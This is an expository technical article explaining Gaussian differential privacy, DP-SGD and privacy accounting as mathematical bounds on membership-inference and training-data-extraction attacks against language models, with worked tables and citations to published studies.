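# Gaussian differential privacy as a bound on membership inference and training-data extraction in language models

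## Differential privacy and the two attacks on a language model's training data

Differential privacy is a property of some randomised algorithms, which take in a dataset and produce a result that depends partly on chance. An algorithm has the property when adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of any result. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have all used it, as Bu, Dong and colleagues note in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019). In machine learning, the algorithm is the training procedure, the dataset is the training data and the result is the trained model. Gaussian differential privacy (GDP) is a newer form of the property that expresses its strength in one number, mu. This number is relevant to two attacks an outsider might make on a language model. Membership inference is working out whether some text was in the training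 data, and extraction is getting the text itself back out.

### How training text ends up in a model

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its developers train it on an enormous body of text cut into sequences. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with one billion weights, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. A sequence could hold several short documents or part of a long one. For each sequence, the training software compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens and measures the error, called the loss. It then computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change each weight to lower the loss. The software averages the gradients over a batch of sequences, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats with another batch. VaultGemma's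 training took 100,000 of these steps.

The loss is the same whether the model predicts a word well because it has learned English grammar or because it has seen the same sentence forty times. Duplicates in the training data make memorisation more likely. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, report that models trained with the duplicates left in produce ten times as much memorised output as models trained on cleaned data. Larger models also memorise more. A model's weights hold statistical relationships rather than a database of text, as Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, but for some passages these relationships are so strong that ordinary generation can reproduce the passage.

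Extraction means recovering the text of a training record from a model, usually by prompting it. A model has memorised a piece of training text if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model by any means (following Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*). Successful extraction is therefore evidence of memorisation, but an attempt can fail on memorised text if the prompt is poor.

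In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) extracted a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They prompted the model with the book's opening six tokens, "Mr. and Mrs. D", then had it continue from its own output 50 tokens at a time. They added only the next chapter heading where the model tended to stop. The copy had a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

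That book is an extreme case. The same team estimated that the model had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of sequences sampled from Books3, the collection of pirated books that contained it. For most of the 200 books they tested, none of their 14 models reproduced much of the text. They also tested a novel published in 2025, after the model's training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every 50-token passage had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being generated word for word. The baseline is the chance that an attack would succeed if the target record had not been in the training data. It is practically zero for long, distinctive prose but high for a copyright notice, so reproducing a notice is not evidence that the model was trained on any particular book.

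### Membership inference as a game

Membership inference is a more limited attack than extraction because the attacker already has the text and only wants to learn whether it was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces the idea to a demonstration by Homer and colleagues that published genomic statistics could reveal whether a particular person's genome was in the underlying database. Confirming membership can be harmful in itself. If a hospital trains a model only on patients who have a certain infection, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that person's diagnosis.

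Researchers make the question precise by writing it as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker:

1. The challenger takes a dataset and a target record that is not in it, and tosses a fair coin.
2. On heads the challenger adds the record to the dataset. On tails the dataset stays as it was.
3. The challenger trains a model on the result and hands it to the attacker along with the target record.
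4. The attacker says "present" or "absent", and wins if the answer matches the coin.

An attacker who guesses without looking at the model wins half the time, so the baseline is one half. The risk the game measures depends a good deal on who picks the record. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of such games, point out that a random record gives the average person's risk, whereas an attacker who can choose the record will pick an unusual one, so the game measures the worst-case risk. The rest of the data can also vary or stay fixed. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes a version in which the dataset and the record both stay fixed between rounds and only the randomness of training varies. With the worst possible dataset and record, this version very closely matches the guarantee of differential privacy.

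Two rates describe how well an attacker does over many rounds. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of present records that the attacker correctly calls present. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of absent records that the attacker wrongly calls present. The table gives invented counts for two attackers who each play 20,000 rounds, with the record present in half of them.

| | Cautious attacker | Sweeping attacker |
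|---|---|---|
| Says "present", record was in (of 10,000) | 1,010 | 5,500 |
| Says "present", record was out (of 10,000) | 10 | 4,500 |
| TPR | 10.1% | 55% |
| FPR | 0.1% | 45% |
| Right answers overall | 55% | 55% |

The two attackers have the same accuracy because, with a fair coin, accuracy depends only on the difference between TPR and FPR, which is ten percentage points for both. But when the cautious attacker answers "present", it is right 99 times in 100, and more than a thousand people have lost their privacy. The sweeping attacker's "present" is right 55 times in 100, which is hardly worth acting on.

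Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that real attacks can fail in this way. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, and tried the simplest attack, which classifies a record as training data when the model's loss on it is low. The attack was right 60 per cent of the time. But among the one per cent of pictures with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48 per cent of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1 per cent its TPR was zero. Nearly all of its accuracy came from identifying pictures that had *not* been in the training set. Carlini and colleagues concluded that researchers should report the TPR at a low FPR, and this is now standard for most serious attacks. The same figure is the one that matters when an attacker uses membership inference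 as a step in extraction. The attacker generates a large amount of text and has to decide which of it is real training data, so missing a passage is less harmful than a false alarm, which passes off other text as training data.

### Neighbouring datasets and the (ε, δ) guarantee

When one attack on a language model's training data fails, another might still succeed. Differential privacy limits how successful any such attack can be, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

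Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in exactly one record, here by one of them having a record that the other lacks. What counts as a record is for the developer to decide (a sequence, a document, everything one person wrote), and the decision changes what the guarantee is worth. Now let M be a training algorithm with some randomness in it. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set E of possible trained models,

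Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus an allowance δ. The allowance needs to be very small because an algorithm that printed one of a dataset's n records at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. This is why Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, want δ below 1/n.

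The link to the game takes one line. Let E be the set of models that lead the attacker to say "present". The probability of landing in E is the TPR when the record was in the data, and the FPR when it was out. So the definition becomes, as Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, write it,

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ,

together with the same inequality with the two rates swapped. It holds for any rule the attacker might use, however much computing power stands behind it, and even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset. Abadi and colleagues go further and allow for an attacker who *controls* the other records.

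When δ is negligible, the ratio of an attacker's TPR to its FPR can be at most e^ε. The two invented attackers have the same accuracy, but the sweeping attacker's ratio is 55 to 45, which an ε of about 0.2 permits, while the cautious attacker's is 101 to 1, which requires an ε of at least 4.6. VaultGemma's developers trained it with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, an attacker with an FPR of 0.1 per cent can reach a TPR of at most about 0.74 per cent against that training procedure, compared with the cautious attacker's 10.1 per cent.

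### One step of private training

Ordinary training doesn't limit how much one record can affect the model, because a single strange record can have a gradient of any size. Abadi and colleagues add noise during training, using a method called differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). They rejected adding noise to the finished weights because nobody has a useful bound on how far one record can move the final weights of a deep network. The noise would have to cover the worst conceivable case, which would make the model useless. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, call DP-SGD the canonical algorithm for training private deep learning models.

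Each training step samples a batch by including each training record independently, with the same small probability q. The batch size varies a little from step to step, and L is its expected value.

To clip gradients, the software computes a separate gradient g for each record in the batch and scales any gradient longer than a limit C down to length C, keeping its direction. It leaves the other gradients unchanged. Each g therefore becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its length, and one of length 0.4 stays the same.

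The software sums the clipped gradients and adds independent random noise to each coordinate of the sum. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.

*Update.* It divides the noisy sum by L, multiplies by the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights.

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient before summing, because clipping only the sum would still let one record dominate the batch. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, identifies computing these separate gradients as the slowest part of DP-SGD. With clipping, removing one record from the batch changes the sum by at most C. The noise has standard deviation σC, so anyone trying to detect that record from the noisy sum has to detect a shift of at most 1/σ standard deviations, whatever the value of C.

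For VaultGemma, σ was about 0.61, so the largest possible shift is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is not hard to notice. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the sampling, since the attacker does not know which of the 100,000 steps used the record, if any did. Software called an accountant calculates the guarantee for the whole run from the noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps. A better accounting method can prove a stronger guarantee for the same training and noise. For one setting with 10,000 steps, the method that Abadi and colleagues introduced gave an ε of 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34.

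Privacy on these terms makes a model much less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, VaultGemma scored 11 per cent against 40 for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of about the same size, and its developers judged it about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. They also tried to extract its training text by prompting it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50 exactly or nearly exactly. Every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had reproduced some of its training text, but VaultGemma reproduced none that they could detect.

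This null result is encouraging, but it is modest evidence because the test used only one prompt length. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, prompts of 50 tokens extracted about 12.5 per cent of the novel and prompts of 800 tokens extracted nearly 80 per cent. The proof is a stronger reason to trust VaultGemma because it does not depend on the choice of prompt.

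However, the guarantee can look stronger or weaker depending on how it is stated. A run of DP-SGD satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, but developers usually publish only one. In an image classifier example from Gomez and colleagues, the full curve limits an attacker at 10 per cent FPR to a TPR of at most 61 per cent. A single pair of the kind usually published, with δ at 10⁻⁵, limits the TPR only to 99.95 per cent at the same FPR. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting mu instead. A training algorithm is mu-GDP if detecting any one record is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether it came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on mu, both with standard deviation 1.

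Mu is simple to picture, and a small value means good privacy. It describes how a training algorithm treats one record, whereas a worried author or patient wants to know about one finished model and a text that may have been in its training data many times. What does mu limit, and can an auditor use it to measure how much a model has memorised?

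## The Gaussian trade-off function as a limit on membership inference

Mu limits how well any attacker can do in the membership game, and it does so at every false positive rate at once. The limit comes from hypothesis testing, the part of statistics that deals with choosing between two explanations of the same evidence. Here the evidence is a trained model, and the attacker chooses between two hypotheses:

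- H₀: the training data was D, which does not contain the target record.
- H₁: the training data was D′, which is D with the target record added.

Because training is random, each hypothesis gives a probability distribution over possible models. Let P be the distribution of models trained on D, and Q the distribution of models trained on D′. An attack is a rule that takes a model and outputs "present" or "absent", possibly choosing at random in doubtful cases. Its FPR is the probability of "present" under P, its TPR is the probability of "present" under Q, and its miss rate is 1 − TPR. These rates are averages over training runs, so the evidence in a particular released model can be stronger or weaker.

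An attacker can make either kind of error rarer by accepting more of the other kind. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe this exchange with a trade-off function:

T(P, Q)(α) = the lowest miss rate of any rule whose FPR is at most α.

If the record does not affect training, P and Q are the same, and the attacker can do no better than guess "present" with probability α. That rule misses a fraction 1 − α of members, so the trade-off function is a straight line from 1 down to 0. When P and Q differ, the curve falls below this line, and a lower curve means the record is easier to detect. The curve is always convex because an attacker can choose randomly between two rules to reach any point on the straight line that joins them.

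A training algorithm M is mu-GDP if T(M(D), M(D′)) lies on or above the curve G_mu for every pair of neighbouring datasets, with either one as H₀. G_mu is the trade-off function for telling N(0,1) from N(mu,1). To find its formula, we need to know the best rule an attacker could use.

### The best possible attack

Imagine a training procedure with only four possible outcomes, with these invented probabilities:

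| Trained model | Probability without the record | Probability with the record | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |
| X | 30% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Y | 15% | 25% | 1.7 |
| Z | 5% | 25% | 5.0 |

Suppose the attacker will accept an FPR of 20 per cent. Answering "present" for models Y and Z gives exactly that FPR and a TPR of 50 per cent. Answering "present" for model X two times in three gives the same FPR but a TPR of only 20 per cent. The attacker does best by answering "present" for the model with the highest ratio of TPR to FPR first, then working down the ratios until the FPR reaches 20 per cent.

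The Neyman–Pearson lemma generalizes this. For any FPR, the most powerful rule computes the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed model under H₁ divided by its probability under H₀, and outputs "present" when the ratio is above some threshold h. If the ratio is exactly h, the rule may choose at random. The proof is an exchange argument. Any other rule with the same FPR must output "present" less often for some models above the threshold and more often for others below it. Each percentage point of FPR removed above the threshold lowers TPR by at least h points, and each point added below it raises TPR by at most h, so the exchange can't increase TPR.

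Nobody can compute this ratio for a real language model, because that would require knowing how probable one exact set of weights is under two different datasets, so practical attacks approximate it. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) describes how LiRA, the attack that Carlini and colleagues introduced, does this. The attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with the target record and some without, fits a normal distribution to each group's outputs on that record, and checks which distribution better fits the real model's output. RMIA, a more recent attack, compares the target record with other records from the same population. These attacks use a model's outputs on a few records rather than all its weights, and they estimate the probabilities from a limited number of shadow models. A better attack could therefore succeed where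 these fail, but a bound on the likelihood-ratio test covers every attack.

### The formula for the curve

For two normal distributions the likelihood ratio is easy to compute. If x is the number drawn, the density of N(mu,1) at x divided by the density of N(0,1) at x is

exp(mu·x − mu²/2).

This rises steadily with x, so "the ratio is above a threshold" means the same as "x is above a threshold", and the best rule is to answer "present" whenever x exceeds some number t. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a draw from N(0,1) falls below t. Then

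FPR = 1 − Φ(t), and miss rate = Φ(t − mu).

Setting the FPR to α gives t = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), and substituting this into the miss rate gives

G_mu(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − mu).

It is easier to use in terms of the true positive rate. Since the TPR is 1 minus the miss rate, and the normal distribution is symmetric, every attack on a mu-GDP training algorithm satisfies

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + mu).

The formula for the bound converts the FPR into a position on the standard normal curve, moves it mu standard deviations to the right, and converts it back into a probability, which is the highest possible TPR. For an FPR of 1 per cent, the position is −2.33. With mu = 1 it moves to −1.33, and 9.2 per cent of the normal distribution lies below that point, so no attack with an FPR of 1 per cent can have a TPR above 9.2 per cent. Gomez and colleagues tabulate these limits for values of mu up to 2. The table below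 gives a selection, with a row for mu = 3 calculated from the same formula.

| mu | Highest TPR at 0.01% FPR | at 0.1% FPR | at 1% FPR | at 10% FPR | Largest possible TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03% | 0.23% | 1.9% | 15% | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 0.48% | 3.4% | 22% | 20 points |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 39% | 38 points |
| 1.5 | 1.3% | 5.6% | 20% | 59% | 55 points |
| 2 | 4.3% | 14% | 37% | 76% | 68 points |
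| 3 | 24% | 46% | 75% | 96% | 87 points |

Dong and colleagues call mu = 0.5 reasonably private, mu = 1 borderline and mu = 3 basically non-private. These labels are a matter of judgement, but the table shows why someone might draw the lines there. At mu = 3, an attacker can keep both error rates down to 7 per cent at the same time. Going from mu = 1 to mu = 2 multiplies the highest TPR by about two at an FPR of 10 per cent, and by thirteen at an FPR of 0.01 per cent, where an attacker can be more confident.

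The bound also distinguishes the two invented attackers from the membership game, who were both right 55 per cent of the time. Rearranging the inequality gives mu ≥ Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR). The sweeping attacker's TPR of 55 per cent and FPR of 45 per cent are possible only if the training algorithm's mu is at least 0.25, while the cautious attacker's rates of 10.1 per cent and 0.1 per cent require a mu of at least 1.81.

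### The largest gap between the two rates

Many papers describe an attack by its advantage, which is TPR minus FPR. For a threshold t, the advantage against the pair of normal distributions is Φ(mu − t) − Φ(−t). Raising t slightly loses true positives in proportion to the height of the N(mu,1) curve at t, and removes false positives in proportion to the height of the N(0,1) curve there. The advantage is largest where the two heights are equal, and by symmetry that is halfway between the centres, at t = mu/2. The maximum is therefore

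Φ(mu/2) − Φ(−mu/2) = 2Φ(mu/2) − 1.

Under mu-GDP, the largest possible gap between a membership inference attack's true and false positive rates is 2Φ(mu/2) − 1, which is about 0.4 × mu for small mu. If a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training data, the highest possible accuracy is Φ(mu/2), which is 60 per cent for mu = 0.5 and 69 per cent for mu = 1. But the attack that reaches 69 per cent has a false positive rate of 31 per cent, so it is of little use to anyone who needs to be sure about a particular record.

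The advantage is still useful for comparing guarantees, and it shows how much a single (ε, δ) pair leaves out. The best attacker's advantage equals the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of models. The best earlier method uses the final ε and δ to bound the advantage by (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). For one DP-SGD setting with ε = 4, that gives about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2022) instead bounds the distance directly from the noise and sampling rate of each training step, which gives about 0.36 for the same setting.

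Their proof replaces the training steps one at a time, starting with the last. In the simpler replacement step, the attacker sees a single number, which is either pure noise or noise plus a shift that is present with probability q, the sampling rate. Each replacement can only make the attacker's job easier. Because the new step does not depend on the earlier ones, they can move it to the front and repeat the argument on the step that is now last. This leaves a standard comparison between a normal distribution and a mixture of normal distributions, which they compute by simulation. The result is exact for the worst case and assumes an attacker as strong as the one in differential privacy, who picks the target and every other record.

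A bound on the advantage alone limits only the largest gap between TPR and FPR. A bound of 0.36 still allows an attacker to have a TPR of 36 per cent with no false positives, which would be a serious privacy failure. Mu-GDP gives nearly the same bound on the advantage and also limits the TPR at low FPRs. By the conversion table of Gomez and colleagues, ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to mu = 0.92, for which 2Φ(mu/2) − 1 is 0.35. At an FPR of 0.1 per cent, the same mu limits the TPR to about 1.5 per cent. Most of the improvement in the advantage bound from 0.97 to 0.36 therefore comes from no longer summarising the guarantee as a single (ε, δ) pair, and a developer who reports mu gets that improvement too.

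### When few of the candidates are members

In the fair-coin game, a candidate has a one-in-two chance of being a member before the attacker looks at the model. Members may be much rarer when someone tests a large set of documents against a language model. Suppose there are a million candidates and one in 1,000 is a member. At an FPR of 1 per cent, the attacker wrongly labels 9,990 of the 999,000 non-members as "present". At an FPR of 0.01 per cent, the attacker wrongly labels about 100. The table shows the most members an attacker can find, on average, and the precision, which is the share of "present" answers that are right.

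| mu | Members found at 1% FPR (of 1,000) | Precision | Members found at 0.01% FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 | 0.3% | 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 92 | 0.9% | 3 | 3% |
| 2 | 372 | 3.6% | 43 | 30% |

At an FPR of 1 per cent, even if an attack found all 1,000 members, only 9 per cent of the records it flagged would be members. The precision in that column is low mostly because members are rare, rather than because of mu.

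In general, the odds of membership after a "present" answer are the prior odds multiplied by TPR/FPR. Lassila and colleagues derive the optimal attack in this form, where the prior probability λ adds a constant, log(λ/(1 − λ)), to the evidence from the model. If the prior is the same for every candidate, it changes where the attacker should set the threshold but not how the candidates rank. The prior does not depend on how the developer trained the model. For a well-known web page it may be close to 1, and then nearly every "present" answer will be right whatever mu is.

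How high can precision go if the attacker is willing to say "present" very rarely? Under ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, there is a ceiling. Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Membership Inference*, prove that precision is at most

1 / (1 + e^(−ε)·(1 − p)/p),

where p is the prior probability that the record is in the training set. For ε = 2 and p = 0.01 this is 6.9 per cent, at any threshold. The reason is that TPR/FPR can never exceed e^ε.

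Mu-GDP does not cap TPR/FPR, which can keep growing as the FPR falls. For mu = 1, the maximum ratio is 3.9 at an FPR of 10 per cent, 9.2 at 1 per cent and 33 at 0.01 per cent. Thudi and colleagues give an example of a one-weight model trained for a single step, where the record shifts the weight by 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 4. That makes mu about 0.25, which is strong privacy, but precision still approaches 100 per cent as the attacker's threshold becomes more extreme.

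The risk in that example is smaller than it sounds, because with even prior odds, an attacker who wants to be right 90 per cent of the time would detect the record less than once in 10¹⁷ training runs. The same calculation is more worrying for larger values of mu. If one candidate in the pile in 1,000 is a member and the attacker wants half of their "present" verdicts to be correct, they can find about one member in five billion at mu = 1, but about 1.5 per cent of members at mu = 2. Between those two values, confident identification of rare members goes from practically impossible to feasible for a determined attacker, provided the attacker has an optimal test and the training algorithm leaks as much as its guarantee permits.

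Thudi and colleagues extend their ceiling to (ε, δ) guarantees, but there it only holds for attacks whose TPR is well above δ. The ceiling limits how likely a record is to be in the training set when an attacker says it is, which is what a person worried about their record would want to know. It assumes that each record in some larger pool was included or left out independently of the others. A developer can make that true by drawing the training set at random from a larger collection. Thudi and colleagues recommend this as a defence because it lowers p, the probability that a record is included, though it also means training on less data. They tested it with LiRA on two standard sets of small images, and the sampling rate affected the attack's precision much more than ε did. Part of that effect is automatic, because lowering p also lowers the precision of an attacker who calls every record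 a member. But LiRA's improvement over this trivial attacker also shrank at low sampling rates.

### What the attacker may know and do

As with (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the guarantee holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows, or chose, every other record. The attacker may also know the architecture, the training code, the final weights and, for DP-SGD, the noisy gradient at every step. Only the random choices made during training must stay secret, namely the noise and, where the guarantee relies on sampling, which records went into which batch.

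An attacker who knows less than this can't do better. Suppose the attacker doesn't know D and can only average over possible datasets. For each dataset, the TPR is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + mu). This curve is concave, so the average TPR is at most the curve's value at the average FPR. The argument requires the other records to have the same distribution whether or not the target is included. That can fail with text, because if a news story is in the training data, reprints of it probably are too, and the attacker may be detecting the reprints.

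Most people who attack a language model never see its weights and can only send prompts and read the replies. The mu-GDP guarantee still limits these attacks because of post-processing, the property that no computation on the output of a mu-GDP algorithm can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the training data again. Suppose that some test on the processed output, such as the replies to a thousand prompts, had error rates below the trade-off curve. Then an attacker with the weights could run the same processing and test and get the same error rates, which contradicts the guarantee for the weights. The bound therefore covers any prompting strategy, any statistic computed from the model's probabilities, and any version of the model that someone has compressed or fine-tuned on unrelated data.

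Dong and colleagues point out that a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell gives a converse. If T(P′, Q′) is nowhere below T(P, Q), a single randomised procedure turns a draw from P into a draw from P′ and a draw from Q into a draw from Q′. For a mu-GDP training algorithm and a particular pair of neighbouring datasets, this means that someone could in principle generate a full set of model weights, with exactly the right distribution, from one number drawn from N(0,1) if the target record was out and from N(mu,1) if it was in. A model with billions of weights therefore holds no more information about whether that record was in the data than the one number does.

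### Adding up several releases

A developer may train several models on the same data, and each model goes through many training steps. If one algorithm is mu₁-GDP and another is mu₂-GDP, releasing the outputs of both is mu-GDP with

mu = √(mu₁² + mu₂²).

After two releases, the attacker in the worst case sees two independent numbers, which form a point drawn from a round normal distribution centred on either (0, 0) or (mu₁, mu₂). A round distribution looks the same from every direction, so the attacker can rotate the plane until both centres lie on one axis. The coordinate along that axis is then a single draw from one of two normal distributions whose centres are √(mu₁² + mu₂²) apart, and the other coordinate is pure noise. The distance between the centres is the combined mu, so releases at 0.6 and 0.8 combine to 1.0, as do a hundred releases at 0.1 each. Dong and colleagues prove that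 this rule still holds when each algorithm takes earlier outputs into account. The rule must cover this case to apply to gradient descent, because every gradient depends on the current weights.

For a record known to be in the batch, one step of DP-SGD is (1/σ)-GDP. If every record took part in all T steps, the whole run would have mu = √T/σ. For VaultGemma, with 100,000 steps and σ of about 0.61, mu would be more than 500, which is essentially no privacy. Random sampling makes the actual guarantee far stronger, but it turns the shifted normal distribution into a mixture, so the formula √T/σ no longer applies and finding mu requires a privacy accountant.

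Composition is also the main reason for using a normal distribution as the standard of comparison. Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for privacy: when an algorithm consists of many steps that each reveal very little, its trade-off function approaches G_mu for some mu, whatever the individual steps' trade-off functions are. Convergence can be fast. Ten steps that are each ε-differentially private with ε = 1/√10 have a combined trade-off function within 0.013 of G₁.

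### The cost in accuracy and the case for a weaker attacker

Some of the accuracy that a model loses to private training is unavoidable. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a basic statistical task, estimating a population's average from n records of d measurements each. When d is larger than n, some differentially private algorithms have a typical error per measurement of roughly √d/n. If any algorithm, private or not, has an error far below that, an attacker who knows the true population average can identify members of the dataset.

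The attack subtracts the true average from both the published estimate and the target record, multiplies the two differences measurement by measurement, and sums the products to get a score. For someone who wasn't in the data, the score has mean zero and a standard deviation of at most α√d. For members, it averages about d/n, because each record pulls the sample average slightly towards itself and an accurate estimate has to follow the sample. Once d/n is much larger than α√d, the attack can tell members from non-members, however the algorithm arrives at its estimate. The theorem is only about averages, but training a model involves estimating averages too, since each step uses an average gradient, so it would be surprising if language models could avoid this kind of trade-off altogether.

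Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023), in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, try to preserve more of the model's utility by assuming a weaker attacker. This attacker sees the model's weights and knows what the data generally looks like, but can't choose or see the other training records. Those records and the target are all drawn at random from a population. A training algorithm is mu-GMIP if this attacker's error rates lie on or above the G_mu curve. mu-GDP uses the same curve, but mu-GMIP is a weaker guarantee. Every mu-GDP algorithm is also mu-GMIP, but a mu-GMIP algorithm may have no differential privacy at all.

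Because this attacker is uncertain about the other records, less noise has to be added. To tell whether one gradient is part of a batch average, the attacker has to distinguish its effect from the natural variation of the other gradients. In one experiment, Leemann and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image classifier, which has 650 weights, on CIFAR-10. By their analysis, this needed no added noise for any mu above 0.86. For most values of mu, their models were considerably more accurate than models that satisfied mu-GDP with the same mu.

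The assumptions are harder to accept for a language model. Leemann and colleagues suggest their attacker model for settings such as hospitals, where only trusted staff can add records. But anyone with a website can try to get text into a training set gathered from the web. The error rates are also averages over typical records, so a few very unusual records can be badly exposed without changing mu much. The proof also needs a limit on how unusual a gradient can be.

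The number of weights is a bigger obstacle. Without added noise, mu for a single training step is roughly √(d/n), where d is now the number of weights being trained and n is the number of records in the batch. With 650 weights, a batch of several thousand images makes mu small. With a billion weights, a batch would need about a billion records to bring mu for one step down to 1.

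## Finding the value of mu for a language-model training run

The noise multiplier σ, the number of steps T, and the sampling rate q determine the mu of a DP-SGD run, regardless of the model's size. If every record enters every batch, mu is √T/σ. Sampling brings it far below that value, but how far is hard to determine. A short formula estimates mu but can understate the risk. Accounting software computes the real trade-off curve, but the developer still has to find a Gaussian curve that fits under it.

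### The central-limit formula

In the worst case, everything that one training step reveals about the target record comes down to a single number x, as Chua, Kumar and colleagues set out in *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024). This is the noisy sum of gradients, measured along the direction of the target's gradient in units of the clipping limit C, after the attacker has subtracted what the other records contributed. Without the record, x comes from N(0, σ²). With the record in the dataset, x comes from N(1, σ²) with probability q, when the batch includes the record, and from N(0, σ²) otherwise. The likelihood ratio for the step is therefore

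1 − q + qR, where R = exp((x − ½)/σ²).

R is the ratio the attacker would use if the record were certain to be in the batch. When q is small, the logarithm of the whole expression is roughly q(R − 1). If the record is absent, R has mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1, so over T steps the logarithms add up to a total with variance of about q²T(e^(1/σ²) − 1). By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms is close to normal. In the reference problem of telling N(0,1) from N(mu,1), the log-likelihood ratio is also normal, with variance mu². Setting the two variances equal gives

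mu ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

Bu and colleagues derive this formula, using p instead of q. It becomes exact in the limit where T grows and q shrinks so that q√T approaches a constant.

When σ is large, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², and the formula reduces to q√T/σ. Sampling then multiplies mu by q. Below a σ of about 1, the exponential makes mu rise much faster as σ falls. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies mu by 5.6, whereas doubling the number of steps multiplies it by only 1.4.

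Bu and colleagues presented the formula as a sharper analysis than the moments accountant, which Abadi and colleagues had introduced with DP-SGD. For a classifier of handwritten digits with σ = 0.7, the formula gave mu = 1.13, which corresponds to ε = 5.07 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The moments accountant gave ε = 7.10 for the same run. Bu and colleagues suggested that developers could use the difference to add less noise and get a more accurate model.

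That suggestion is risky. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, computed upper and lower bounds on the true ε for a run with q = 0.001 and σ = 0.8, at δ = 10⁻⁷. The two bounds nearly coincided, with the moments accountant's ε well above them and the formula's ε well below. So only part of the formula's improvement over the moments accountant is real, and the rest comes from underestimating ε, which overstates the privacy protection.

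The error comes from steps that reveal far more than usual. When the record is in the batch and the noise happens to push x in the same direction as the record does, R can be in the thousands. These steps are too rare to change the variance much, so they have little effect on the formula, and the normal distribution underestimates the probability of large totals. A δ of 10⁻⁷ depends on events about that rare, where the approximation is worst.

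### Computing the curve numerically

An accountant avoids the approximation by working with the full distribution of the log-likelihood ratio, called the privacy loss. Privacy losses from successive steps add up, so the distribution of the total is the one-step distribution combined with itself T times by convolution. The accountant of Gopi and colleagues truncates the one-step distribution, rounds it to a grid of evenly spaced values, and convolves it using the fast Fourier transform. The result gives the smallest δ for every ε, which is equivalent to the whole trade-off curve.

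Rounding introduces a small error at each step, and over 100,000 steps those errors could add up to more than the answer itself. Gopi and colleagues shift the grid so that the rounded distribution has the same mean as the original. The errors then tend to cancel, and their total grows with √T instead of T. Gopi and colleagues tested the program on the case q = 1, where mu is exactly √T/σ, and the known curve lay between their upper and lower bounds.

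The calculation assumes that the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step, although most attackers see at most the final weights. Chua and colleagues cite a proof that hiding the intermediate steps does not, in general, improve the guarantee without further assumptions about the loss function.

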